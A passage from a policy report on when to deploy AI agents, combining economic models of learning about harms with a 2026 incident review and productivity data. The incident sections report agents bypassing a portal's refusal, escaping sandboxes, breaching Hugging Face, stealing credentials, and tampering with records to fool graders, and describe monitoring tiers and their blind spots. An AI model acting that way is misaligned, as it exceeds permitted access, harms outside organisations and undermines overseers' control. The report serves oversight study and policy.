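The limit works only for actions that the bank can count. If the scheduling agent in the earlier example belonged to another company, the invitation would not pass through the bank's gate, and the other company's gate could not detect that the text came from a credit file. A bank that followed this approach consistently would not let its agent pass any customer data to other firms' agents until the agents carried identifiers that both companies recognised and the companies could connect their records.

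## Whether early deployment teaches what needs watching

A bank that withholds a risky permission from an AI agent until it has better evidence also gives up what it would have learned by granting it. Two economics papers model this trade-off and give nearly opposite advice because they make different assumptions about how people learn about harms. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) assumes that people learn about them as time passes, which favours slow adoption. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) can favour early adoption because it assumes that people learn by using the technology.

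Both papers cite the 2023 open letter that asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. But both papers model the adoption of AI across the economy, so they are more relevant to a pause in deployment than to a pause in training. Neither paper discusses agents or their records.

### When knowledge comes with time

Acemoglu and Lensman imagine an economy of many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If so, the disaster happens at a random time and damages every sector using the technology. Each of those sectors then has a probability η of being unable to switch back. The paper's example is ChatGPT in secondary schools, which may be impossible to remove even after it becomes clear that students are learning less.

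Let μ be the probability that a disaster is coming, λ the rate at which it would arrive if it were, *G* the immediate gain from switching a sector, and *K* the lasting loss if that sector gets stuck. A planner who counts everyone's gains and losses would switch the sector only when

*G* > μ × λ × η × *K*.

Each year without a disaster lowers μ, so the planner starts with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and adds the others as confidence grows. In the paper's numerical example, μ starts at 20%, a disaster that is coming takes 20 years to arrive on average, half of the sectors using the technology can't switch back, and the damage is between one and five times a sector's output. After 20 years without a disaster, μ falls to about 8%. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one. If it grows 1.8 points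 faster, full adoption takes almost 60 years, because the potential damage grows with the technology's capabilities.

That timetable is a poor guide for agents because it depends heavily on the 20-year wait, whereas an agent that mixes up applicants who share a name may do so in its first week. Acemoglu and Lensman also say that the true values of their parameters are hugely uncertain.

As η approaches zero, so does the right-hand side of the formula, and the planner should adopt the technology as soon as it is better than the old one, even if a disaster is likely. The prospect of learning more therefore justifies delay only if there is also a risk of being unable to switch back. This result depends on everyone recognising the disaster when it comes and switching back at once if they can, which is a strong assumption about observability.

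Firms in the model adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. A regulator could correct this with taxes that differ by sector. It could also let safer sectors adopt freely and bar the most dangerous ones until a set date, an approach the paper calls a regulatory sandbox. This is a form of conditional deployment, though the date does not depend on whether monitoring has improved.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the speed of learning doesn't depend on how many sectors adopt the technology. They consider this reasonable because people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. But they acknowledge that early adoption may help people learn, and that this could justify experiments in a few sectors.

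### When knowledge comes from use

In Gans's model, learning depends on adoption. In the first of two periods, a planner chooses the scale of adoption, *x*₁, between 0 and 1. In each period, full adoption brings a benefit *b* and, if the technology is harmful, also does damage *d*. The probability that it is harmful is μ. Since *d* is greater than *b*, nobody would knowingly keep a harmful technology. The planner multiplies second-period results by a discount factor δ, which is less than 1.

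If the technology is harmful, the planner finds out after the first period with probability *x*₁, which is 0 with no use and 1 with full use.

Suppose that the planner can reverse adoption. Full adoption is worth *b* − μ*d* on average in the first period. If the technology proves harmful, the planner withdraws it and gets nothing in the second period, and otherwise gets *b*. The total is

*b* − μ*d* + δ(1 − μ)*b*,

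so adoption is worthwhile when

μ ≤ (1 + δ)*b* / (*d* + δ*b*).

The January 2024 draft prints the denominator as *d* − δ*b*, but the expression above follows from the draft's own objective. With *b* = 1, *d* = 3 and δ = 0.9, the planner should adopt if the probability of harm is at most 49%, whereas the printed version would put the limit at 90%. A planner who could learn nothing would adopt only up to 33%. Between 33% and 49%, the planner should therefore accept an expected loss in the first period to find out whether the technology is safe.

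If adoption is irreversible, the planner must keep at least the first-period scale in the second period, even after discovering harm. A larger trial is then more likely to reveal a problem but also leaves more of it in place. The best first-period scale is

*x*₁ = 1/2 + (*b* − μ*d*) / (2δμ(*d* − *b*)),

kept between 0 and 1. (The draft prints this fraction differently too.) With a 30% probability of harm and *d* = 3, the planner should start at 0.59. A planner who could learn nothing would adopt fully at once, because the expected benefit exceeds the expected damage, so in this case the chance to learn is a reason to go more slowly.

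With *d* = 3.5, the expected damage slightly exceeds the benefit, so a planner who could learn nothing would no longer adopt, but one who can learn should start at a scale of 0.46. With *d* = 4, the formula still gives a scale of 0.38, but adopting at that scale would produce an expected loss of 0.065, so it is better not to adopt.

Gans also puts Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption into this two-period setting and calls it "lab learning". If adoption is reversible, the planner can use the technology while waiting for laboratory results, so the prospect of those results doesn't affect the first-period decision. If adoption is irreversible, waiting is attractive even when the laboratory has a fairly low chance of detecting harm that exists. With *d* = 3 and a 30% probability of harm, the planner should wait if that chance is more than about 19%.

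Which assumption is closer to the truth depends on the harm. Gans notes that testing before release is common for drugs and buildings, and that it works when what is being tested behaves the same way outside the laboratory. It is less reliable when people change their behaviour in response. A social media algorithm can look harmless in a short test but have wider effects once deployed. Bank staff can use old applications to test whether the onboarding agent matches birth dates, but that test won't show whether loan officers stop reading the files after six months of mostly good ratings.

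*Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's plain-language summary of Gans's argument, says that the case for a pause depends on learning during it. The bank would meet that condition if it spent the pause testing its agent on old applications and fixing its logs, but probably not if it simply switched the agent off for a year.

### Harm that nobody notices

Gans says a key assumption is that full adoption resolves all uncertainty, but argues that the conclusion still holds if adoption resolves enough of it. When records are poor, it is doubtful that adoption resolves even that much.

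Suppose a fault affects a fraction *f* of an agent's tasks, and someone recognises each failure with probability *r*. The chance of recognising at least one failure in *n* tasks is

1 − (1 − *f* × *r*)ⁿ,

if the failures are independent. For a fault in one task in 1,000, the bank's 100 agents would need less than a day to reach a 95% chance of discovery if staff recognised every failure. If staff recognise only one failure in 100, the agents would need 60 days. If *r* is zero, as it nearly is for the harsh ratings in one district, no number of tasks is enough.

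This example adds the problem to the reversible version of Gans's model. It is not from Gans's paper, and its numbers are hypothetical. A bank is deciding whether to put its onboarding agent into full use now or wait a year, considering the next three years. The agent brings a benefit *b* each year. With probability μ, it has a hidden fault that does damage *d* each year it is in use. If the bank deploys now, it notices the fault by the end of the first year with probability *q*₀. If it misses the fault then, it notices by the end of the second year with probability *q*₁. The bank withdraws the agent once it notices the fault.

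If the bank waits, it starts in the second year with better records and the same probability *q*₁ of noticing that year. Deploying now is then better when

(*b* − μ*d*) + μ*q*₀(*d* − *b*)[δ + δ²(1 − *q*₁)] > 0,

provided that deployment in the later years is worthwhile. The term *b* − μ*d* is the expected gain or loss from the extra year of use. The rest is the value of finding the fault early. Early discovery spares the bank a harmful second year, and it also spares a harmful third year if the bank would otherwise have missed the fault in the second.

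The table uses *b* = 1, μ = 0.3 and δ = 0.9. Each score is the expected benefit minus the expected damage over three years, with later years discounted. The last row drops the assumption that monitoring improves equally on both paths.

| Damage *d* | Chance of noticing in year 1 | Chance in year 2 if deployed now | Chance in year 2 if the bank waited | Score: deploy now | Score: wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
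| 3 | 20% | 80% | 80% | 0.787 | 0.560 |
| 4 | 20% | 80% | 80% | 0.232 | 0.241 |
| 4 | 20% | 50% | 50% | 0.057 | 0.023 |
| 4 | 50% | 80% | 80% | 0.519 | 0.241 |
| 3 | 20% | 20% | 80% | 0.554 | 0.560 |

With *d* = 3 and equal improvement, deploying now is clearly better than waiting. It would be better even if the bank had no chance of noticing the fault in the first year, because an extra year of use does more good than harm on average. Poor observability alone therefore doesn't justify pausing an agent that people expect to be beneficial, as long as the bank can withdraw it and would improve the monitoring just as fast while using it.

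With *d* = 4, an extra year does more harm than good on average, so deploying early makes sense only if the bank learns enough from it. Waiting is slightly better at a 20% chance of noticing, but deploying is better above about 21% and much better at 50%. The case for deploying early to learn therefore depends on how well the bank can already observe its agents. A bank with good traces has a reason to start early even with a rather worrying agent, while one with poor traces would take the same risk and learn much less.

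With the other numbers unchanged, waiting a year is better than deploying now only if it raises the chance of noticing above about 74%. If the chance rises to only 50% instead of 80%, deploying now is better, although neither option is worth much.

In the last row, the bank that deploys now never improves its monitoring, because the agent is already earning money and nobody insists on improvements. The bank that waits raises its chance of noticing to 80%. Waiting then catches up with deploying now, even with *d* = 3. So people who agree about how harmful an agent might be and how well the bank monitors it today can still disagree about a pause, because they differ on what the bank will build without one.

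Poor detection also makes a year without bad news weaker evidence of safety. If the agent has a 30% chance of being faulty and the bank has an 80% chance of noticing a fault, a quiet year should lower the estimated chance of a fault to about 8%. If the bank has only a 20% chance of noticing, the estimate should fall only to about 26%. A bank that overestimates its monitoring could easily mistake a quiet year for strong evidence of safety. With *d* = 4 and an estimate of 26%, another year of use would still do more harm than good on average, apart from what the bank might learn.

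### Starting small

The bank could run a small trial instead of choosing between full use and none. In Gans's reversible model a small trial is never the best choice, because the chance of discovering a fault grows in proportion to the scale. A trial on 10% of cases would find a fault only 10% of the time. But a bank can watch a small trial much more closely than a full deployment.

If *d* = 4 and the bank first uses the agent on 10% of applications, the expected loss in the first year falls from 0.2 to 0.02. Suppose loan officers check these files carefully enough to give the bank an 80% chance of noticing a fault, and the bank moves to full use in the second year only if they find none. This trial scores 0.986, while both options in the table's second row score less than 0.25. But if the smaller scale cuts the chance of noticing a fault from the original 20% to 2%, the trial scores 0.240,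 about the same as waiting, so its advantage depends almost entirely on the checking.

These scores don't include the staff time that checking takes. A bank that checked less to save time would lose much of the reason for running a trial.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint that has not been through peer review, make a stronger theoretical case for limited release. In their model, the probability that a test on *m* users produces useful information is

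(*m*/κ)^α,

where κ is the number of users at which information is certain and α is less than 1. If α is one half, a test on a quarter of κ already has a 50% chance of being informative. The regulator either allows immediate release or requires a test on a limited group, and after the test it allows wider release or withdraws the system. The model describes how many people must take part but says nothing about what the bank or developer records about them. Better records would presumably lower κ, since each user would provide more evidence.

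Guerreiro and colleagues prefer this procedure to taxing harm, because a developer may be more optimistic than the regulator and the regulator can't observe what the developer believes. They find tests most valuable when uncertainty is high and deployment is reversible. As a recent example of limited release, they cite Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which in April 2026 gave restricted access to the company's Claude Mythos model to learn about its risks before wider deployment.

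In a June commentary, *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) recommended small-scale experiments instead of a pause on AI development, to find harms while people can still limit the damage. His recommendation is closer to conditional deployment than the model's all-or-nothing result suggests.

Other work considers how fast a trial should grow. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study a firm that learns about a technology both by scaling it up and as time passes, and that may ignore harms to others. They recommend that the regulator limit how fast the technology can grow and adjust that limit as the regulator learns. This gives the best worst-case result across the firm's possible preferences and ways of learning. Their model covers both development and deployment. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) reaches a related result for quotas, which should tighten or loosen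 as the regulator's beliefs change.

A bank could limit how fast it deploys an agent by letting it handle 10% of applications, then 20%, then 40%, with an audit of the traces before each increase. But unless the regulator or auditor learns something at each stage, they have no good reason to allow the next increase. If the share rises automatically after a fixed time, a fault that nobody can observe will affect more applications with each increase.

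### Whether the bank can go back

In all of these models, a lot depends on whether a deployment can be reversed. The bank can switch off its onboarding agent in a minute, but it then needs people who can do the work. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (2026) models a population of experts who imitate one another and can lose skills while they rely on AI. In simulations of 10,000 people, adoption rose abruptly once the benefit of AI passed a threshold. When the benefit later fell, the return to independent work was delayed. This result is theoretical and doesn't come from a study of loan officers, but it gives the bank a reason to keep some officers in practice while it uses the agent.

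Agents that work across organisations are harder to withdraw. No single bank can withdraw an agent that customers have given their passwords to, and a poorly designed identifier could become as hard to replace as the internet's routing protocol. Gans's irreversible model fits these cases better, and in that model the prospect of learning can give an optimist reason to start on a smaller scale. The reversible model is a fair approximation for an agent that works only inside the bank, with trained staff ready to take over.

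Withdrawing an agent also doesn't undo what it has already done. In the illustration, the damage stops when the bank withdraws the agent, but a rejected applicant may keep paying more for a loan she took elsewhere. The bank should count those later costs as part of *d*. In the first two rows of the table, raising *d* from 3 to 4 changes the better choice from deploying to waiting.

By the same arithmetic, the bank could deploy now instead of waiting if an officer's review or a quick way to reopen applications lowered the damage, *d*, from 4 to 3. Gans finds that limiting harm and learning through use are partial substitutes when adoption is reversible, so a planner who can keep the damage small has less need to discover it quickly.

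### One planner, one unchanging agent

These calculations assume that whoever decides counts everyone's losses. At the bank, much of the damage falls on applicants. If the bank bears only a third of the damage, it counts a *d* of 4 as 1.33, and an extra year of use seems to bring an expected gain of 0.6. The bank would then deploy at once, even though waiting comes out slightly better for society as a whole. It would also undervalue detecting the fault.

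The illustration also treats the agent as unchanged for three years. If a supplier replaces the underlying model after six months, some of what the bank learned may no longer apply, which reduces the value of both early deployment and a pause spent on testing. But the bank may be able to repair a fault instead of withdrawing the agent, which makes early discovery more valuable because the bank keeps the benefit *b* in the later years. The scores also leave out false alarms and the cost of monitoring, and they use whole years, although many real failures take months to find.

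The choice depends first on μ, how likely the agent is to be harmful, which nobody can measure well for a new kind of agent. With *d* = 4 and the detection rates in the table's second row, the two options are about equal when μ is 0.3. At 0.2 deploying is clearly better, and at 0.4 waiting is better than deploying now. People who disagree about a pause may have different estimates of μ, and better logs at the bank can't settle that disagreement until there is agent activity to record.

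Finally, both papers model a single planner who learns for everyone. In practice, one bank's experience could be useful to a hundred others. Gans notes that when others share the benefits of learning, countries and firms tend to do too little of it, because each would rather let someone else take the risk. The other banks can wait and still learn if the first publishes its failures and the changes it made to its logs, but if it keeps them private, each may have to repeat the same mistake on its own applicants.

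## What unseen failures have cost

In 2026 several AI companies disclosed failures of their own agents, sometimes only after a journalist or a victim had done so. In a few cases we can work out how long the failure went undetected. In March, according to Srikumar and Nguyen, an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it. OpenAI took up to eight weeks to find that one of its agents had broken into a government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

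Three other cases have a start date or a disclosure date but no firm date of discovery. An AI assistant in Australia altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this, according to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026). Google's Gemini model entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test in May. bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* calls this the first known case of an AI leaving a controlled test and entering real systems, but Anthropic's models may have done so earlier. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity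 tests* (2026).

| Incident | Setting | Began | Discovered, and by whom | Disclosed | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's data exposure | Internal use | March | Two hours later | Public by July | Exposure of sensitive user and company data |
| Anthropic's test breaches | Testing | April onwards | By 30 July | 30 July | Entry into three organisations; a malicious software package ran on 15 systems |
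| Google's test breach | Testing | May | Not established | Not established | Entry into three companies' systems |
| Medicare portal | Training or testing | 18 June | By 12 August, by OpenAI (up to eight weeks) | To the government on 10 September | Access to non-public files; no sign of access to patient records |
| Hugging Face attack | Testing | 11 July, three days after the agents got online | By 16 July, by Hugging Face; traced on 20 July by OpenAI (nine days) | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | Theft of credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories |
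| Gym booking | Customer use | By August | Not established | 10 August, by ABC News | Another customer lost a place on a waiting list |
| OpenAI's September escape | Training | 20 September | 15 minutes later, by OpenAI's monitors | By the end of September | Limited access to the internet |

### Most of it happened before deployment

Only the agents at Meta and the gym were doing real work. The other five incidents happened while companies were training or testing their models, so a deployment pause would not have prevented them. A pause could even lead to more such incidents if companies used it to run extra tests. The Hugging Face agents broke into another company during a laboratory test, so the laboratory is not always the safe place to find out about harm that Gans's "lab learning" assumes.

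OpenAI argues that such tests are a poor guide to how its products behave. In its technical report on the attack, it points out that the agents ran without the safeguards it gives customers. In a later experiment, running the models with ChatGPT's usual instructions and supporting software could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. That is the company's own result, and the number of failures also depends on how many tasks agents do. An agent that fails a hundred times less often but does a thousand times as many tasks will produce ten times as many failures.

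The failures also arose in fairly ordinary circumstances. The Medicare portal refused the agent some information, and the agent found a way around the refusal. The gym's assistant sought classes that customers could not yet book. In the test behind the Hugging Face attack, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Customers also ask for things that an agent can't do by permitted means.

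Operators can watch for refused requests, which are easy to log. If a credit bureau turned down a query from a bank's onboarding agent, the bank could monitor the rest of that task more closely in case the agent looked for the credit file elsewhere.

### Eight weeks to discover, four to disclose

The Australian government has tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the Medicare breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the agent was working on a research question about medical spending when it entered the portal early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after searching through billions of training and evaluation runs. The team emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September. OpenAI took up to eight weeks to discover the breach and another four to disclose it.

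The email then went unread for almost 36 hours, because OpenAI had sent it to an address for security tips from the public. The Prime Minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived. Better traces would not have shortened that part of the delay, though an agreed contact for urgent reports might have.

Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calling the impact "relatively minor", and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, saying OpenAI took "way too long" to inform the government. Both could be right. The agent read some program files and settings and created a small test file, and it had probably finished long before anyone could have intervened. But the weakness it found stayed in a live government website for another 12 weeks, and someone malicious could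 also have found it.

It helps to separate the harm an agent does at once from the harm that builds up until somebody notices. If *H*₀ is the immediate harm, *h* is the further harm per hour and *L* is the detection lag in hours, then

total harm = *H*₀ + *h* × *L*.

Faster detection reduces only the harm that builds up before someone notices a failure. At Meta that was probably most of the harm, because data exposed for longer can reach more people. At the gym it was probably small, because the other customer lost the place immediately. The bank's onboarding agent could do both kinds of harm. If it emailed a credit file to a stranger, most of the damage would be immediate, but the harm from rating one district harshly would grow until someone compared the traces.

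Companies don't always disclose the failures they discover. OpenAI agents also took over a German wiki, and the company confirmed this only after Reuters reported it, according to Nolan (2026) in Fortune. Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks. The wiki's administrator was already deleting the agents' pages by 19 June, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*. OpenAI said it had treated the Hugging Face attack as a security incident because it affected the security of OpenAI and others. It classed the wiki episode as misalignment, the industry's term for a model behaving in ways its developers did not intend.

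The choice of category helped determine when outsiders were told. Similarly, a bank could file a wrongly rejected applicant's case as a model quality problem, and the staff who report incidents to a regulator might never see it.

Outsiders were often the first to notice. The wiki's administrator and Hugging Face saw the effects on their own systems. Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI, found another case in its own tests and reported it on 29 July. OpenAI explains in a statement on outside evaluations that a mistake in the test's setup had let the models reach the public internet, and that the name of a fictional target happened to match a real web address.

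### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's staff had seen parts of the problem well before the agents attacked Hugging Face. The technical report from OpenAI gives this sequence:

- On 26 May agents reached the internet from an environment that should have blocked them. At about that time an internal team noticed unauthorised internet access and an improvised message board that agents were using.
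- On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and to the message board, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On 5 July, after an internal service had failed under the agents' traffic, investigators found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.
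- On 8 July agents were back on the internet.

Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, quote the company's admission that some signals "could have triggered an earlier response". More logging would not have helped much on 27 June, because the responders had found the message board and the test continued anyway. Incident-response leaders did not understand at the time how important the board was. An operator can therefore have adequate records and still react too late if nobody has decided which findings must stop the work.

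The delay also affected what the models learned. The model that did most of the damage trained while agents had access to the message board and the internet. Developers train such models by rewarding successful attempts. If an agent succeeds by getting around a barrier and nobody notices, the reward makes it more likely to try it again. OpenAI later found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more frequent during one of the training runs that led to this model.

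In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code in one part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrator access across several groups of servers. Hugging Face published an account on 16 July that blamed an autonomous agent system, and it had called in the FBI before OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents, according to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

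OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, after agents had also broken into its internal systems. The agents had been able to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's cybersecurity monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). An agent with those credentials might be able to interfere with the monitoring. OpenAI found that agents had tried to tamper with their records to fool automated graders, but said none of the attempts it observed had altered the logs its monitors use.

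The companies made the connection on 20 July, when they compared evidence and found the same stolen credentials and outside account in both investigations. Chan and colleagues propose agent identifiers partly to make such matching easier, but identifiers would probably have helped little here, since an agent that breaks in with someone else's credentials has no reason to present its own identifier.

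The cleanup was expensive, though parts of it are hard to price. Within hours, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts created by agents and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. The company began rebuilding the affected group of servers, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model.

### Thirty minutes and fifteen minutes

OpenAI's earlier monitoring focused on internal deployments and its most advanced training runs and did not cover every task in which a model used tools (Campus Technology, *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). In a post on 29 October, OpenAI acknowledged that its monitors for misaligned behaviour had not been running during the tests in which the attack began (Diario TI, *OpenAI*, 2026).

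For the same post, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity through its current monitors. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the breach at Hugging Face. In July, the company did not trace the breach until nine days after it began. OpenAI believes the earlier warning would have given its staff time to step in, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

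A real escape followed in September, when a model in training used a network misconfiguration to reach the internet. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, Business Today reports. Pogled.info's *Пробойната в DNS* and the blogger thezvi's *What Also Happened* both date the escape to 20 September, which fits the 11-day pause in training that followed and ended on 1 October.

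Suppose the bank's agents produce five hidden failures a day, as in the earlier example, and the bank takes as long to discover the fault as in one of these incidents. It would accumulate about 275 failures in eight weeks, or 45 in nine days. In 18 minutes, it would most likely have none beyond the one that raised the alarm.

OpenAI has also changed how it responds to alerts, which matters because an alert alone achieved little on 27 June. Under the new procedure, the teams on call are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. Previously, the test went on unless somebody decided to stop it. A bank could adopt the same rule for its onboarding agent without new software.

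According to Diario TI, the new monitoring works in tiers. Classifiers that use little compute first scan the model's internal activity for signs of trouble. An AI reviewer then reads the agent's reasoning and tool use, and further AI investigators reconstruct the case before the system alerts a human. In a system like this, the later tiers normally never examine what the first one lets through. OpenAI reduces this blind spot by sending a random 5% of the unflagged traffic to the next tier.

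If that sampling works run by run, the chance that at least one of *n* failures of a kind the classifiers always miss reaches the reviewer is

1 − 0.95ⁿ.

A single intrusion like the one at the Medicare portal would have only a one-in-20 chance of being sampled. The sample is more useful against recurring faults, because the chance of it including at least one failure rises to about 50% after 14 such failures and 95% after 59. The reviewer would still have to recognise the failure.

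### How far to trust the fast times

OpenAI ran the replay itself and has published no independent validation of it. Its staff already knew what the attack looked like, and OpenAI says hindsight had helped it get better at finding this kind of behaviour. A replay of one attack also can't show how many other alerts staff would have had to review that day, so a monitor that flagged almost everything would pass the same test.

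The 30-minute figure also depends on which event OpenAI counted from. In OpenAI's timeline, agents reached an outside website just after midnight on 8 July, about 76 hours before the first confirmed leak from Hugging Face's servers. An alert "more than 30 hours" before the breach fits better with an escape late on 9 July, when another agent got out of its sandbox. If OpenAI counted from that escape, some agents had already been online for nearly two days.

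The September escape is better evidence because nobody staged it. But it is a single case, and a company can measure detection time only for the escapes it detects. Both episodes also involved an agent crossing a boundary, and boundaries are fairly easy to define. The bank's agent crosses no boundary when it attaches the wrong woman's credit file to an application, so a monitor built to catch escapes could miss the mistake.

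METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that evaluate AI safety, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring from the inside between 21 July and 11 August, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They found weaknesses that could have let agents avoid monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

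The reviewers also estimated that OpenAI's monitoring could reach only about 75% to 94% of the internal traffic of agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. If failures were spread evenly across that traffic, the monitoring could not have reached about 6% to 25% of them. The estimate describes the system up to 21 July. OpenAI now says it monitors every reward-based training run and every evaluation for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, along with all internal use of its coding agent, Codex.

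This is the only case in the table with a published outside review of the monitoring, and outsiders can read only part of that review. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The reviewers agreed to publish a broad summary and let the company redact sensitive information, and they could not disclose the redactions on their own. Someone deciding whether agents are ready for wider use would have to take much of the evidence on trust.

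### More than 100 notices

OpenAI found the Medicare breach because it had kept old records and later searched them. The same review led it to notify more than 100 organisations of misaligned agent activity by 26 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). NDTV's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* reports that the company is searching about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data and expects this to take months.

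The notices cover more than serious attacks. OpenAI's criteria, quoted by thezvi, include cases where a model may have bypassed security controls or made a service less available, and misaligned behaviour that had some other bad effect on a website. Hugging Face remains the worst case OpenAI has found. But most of these organisations were not on any public list of AI incidents when the review began, and OpenAI did not know how many there were. thezvi criticises OpenAI for releasing the information slowly and for leaving the affected organisations to decide whether to name themselves.

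Such a search takes a long time even when AI does most of the reading. If a search tool wrongly flagged only one harmless run in a million, a billion runs would still produce 1,000 false leads, and investigators would have to rule out each one before they could be confident about the real cases.

The review was possible only because the records existed. If OpenAI had kept only a random one in every 1,000 traces, as engineers sometimes do with network traffic, there would have been less than a 10% chance that the saved traces included any of 100 separate incidents, each confined to a single run. A bank that kept so few records of its agents' work could not notify the people those agents had harmed.

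A search like OpenAI's can also miss things, and there is a rough way to estimate how many. Biologists use a similar method to count animals they can't see. They compare two independent searches and check how far the results overlap. If a company's review finds *A* incidents, outsiders independently notice *B*, and *M* appear on both lists, the estimated total is

*A* × *B* / *M*.

Suppose a review found 100 incidents and outsiders had noticed ten, eight of which were among the 100. The estimated total would be 125, including about 23 that neither had found. To make a real estimate, OpenAI would need to ask each organisation it notifies whether the organisation had already noticed the activity.

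The estimate will be too low if some failures are hard for everyone to see. The table of incidents is biased too, because a failure that began in June and takes a year to surface can't appear in it yet. Its longest lags are therefore probably shorter than the longest real ones.

Companies that deploy agents could compare the failures they find in their traces with their customers' complaints in the same way. At the bank, the woman with the common name might appear on both lists, since she complained and her trace contains a mismatched birth date. An applicant rated slightly harshly because of her district would probably appear on neither.

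## What waiting would forgo

A deployment pause might prevent some failures, but it would also stop agents from doing useful work. The value of that work is hard to estimate because most of the evidence is about what people produce with agents rather than what customers or shareholders gain. The most detailed figures come from software development, where the code agents write is easy to count.

### Much more code, somewhat more software

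In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used the company's records to track 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. It counted their pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect. The average developer wrote 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

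Some of that rise might have happened anyway. When He and colleagues compared each developer with coworkers in the same month, the gain shrank to 1.46 times. Two other methods, which compare AI users only with people who had not yet started, gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. The researchers think these methods understate a gain that grows with use. The figures also cover all use of two products, Cursor and Claude Code, so they combine agents with simpler code suggestions.

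The tools were cheap for what they produced. In April 2026 the company spent $856 per developer on Claude Code, or about $37 for each pull request above the early-2025 level ($61 if AI caused only the 1.46-fold gain). The main uncertainty is what the additional changes were worth, because He and colleagues did not measure what the code accomplished. The changes were larger than before, and more of them were new features and bug fixes.

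The company also gave up some human oversight to get this speed. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68% while the total number grew 3.1-fold, so roughly nine times as many changes went through with no human review. AI reviewers covered much of the gap. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though some problems could take longer to appear. A bank that insisted on human review of every change should expect a smaller gain.

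Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how AI tools affect both the code developers write and the software they release. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and matched AI users with similar developers from a year earlier. Three generations of AI tools together raised commits (saved sets of changes) by about 180%, but releases of finished software by only 30%.

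Even 30% overstates what a pause on agents would forgo, because it includes the effect of autocomplete, which only suggests code as a person types. The table shows the additional effect of each kind of tool separately, 21 to 30 weeks after developers started using it.

| Measure | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
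| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not measured |

The effect on releases also varied by product, from 29% for Claude Code to about zero for OpenAI's Codex, perhaps because the two products have different users. Autonomous agents cannot publish software, so Demirer and colleagues have no figure for how these agents affect releases.

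In four app marketplaces, the researchers found a moderate rise in new apps but no rise in how much people used new apps in their first three months. The apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet. The data also leave out software that companies build for themselves, such as a bank's internal tools, so any benefit from it would not appear.

Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by the work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution (a measure of how easily one input can replace another) of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. At zero, neither could replace the other at all. If code *X* and human effort *H* have equal weight, which is an assumption made here for illustration, the output of one stage is

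*Y* = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3).

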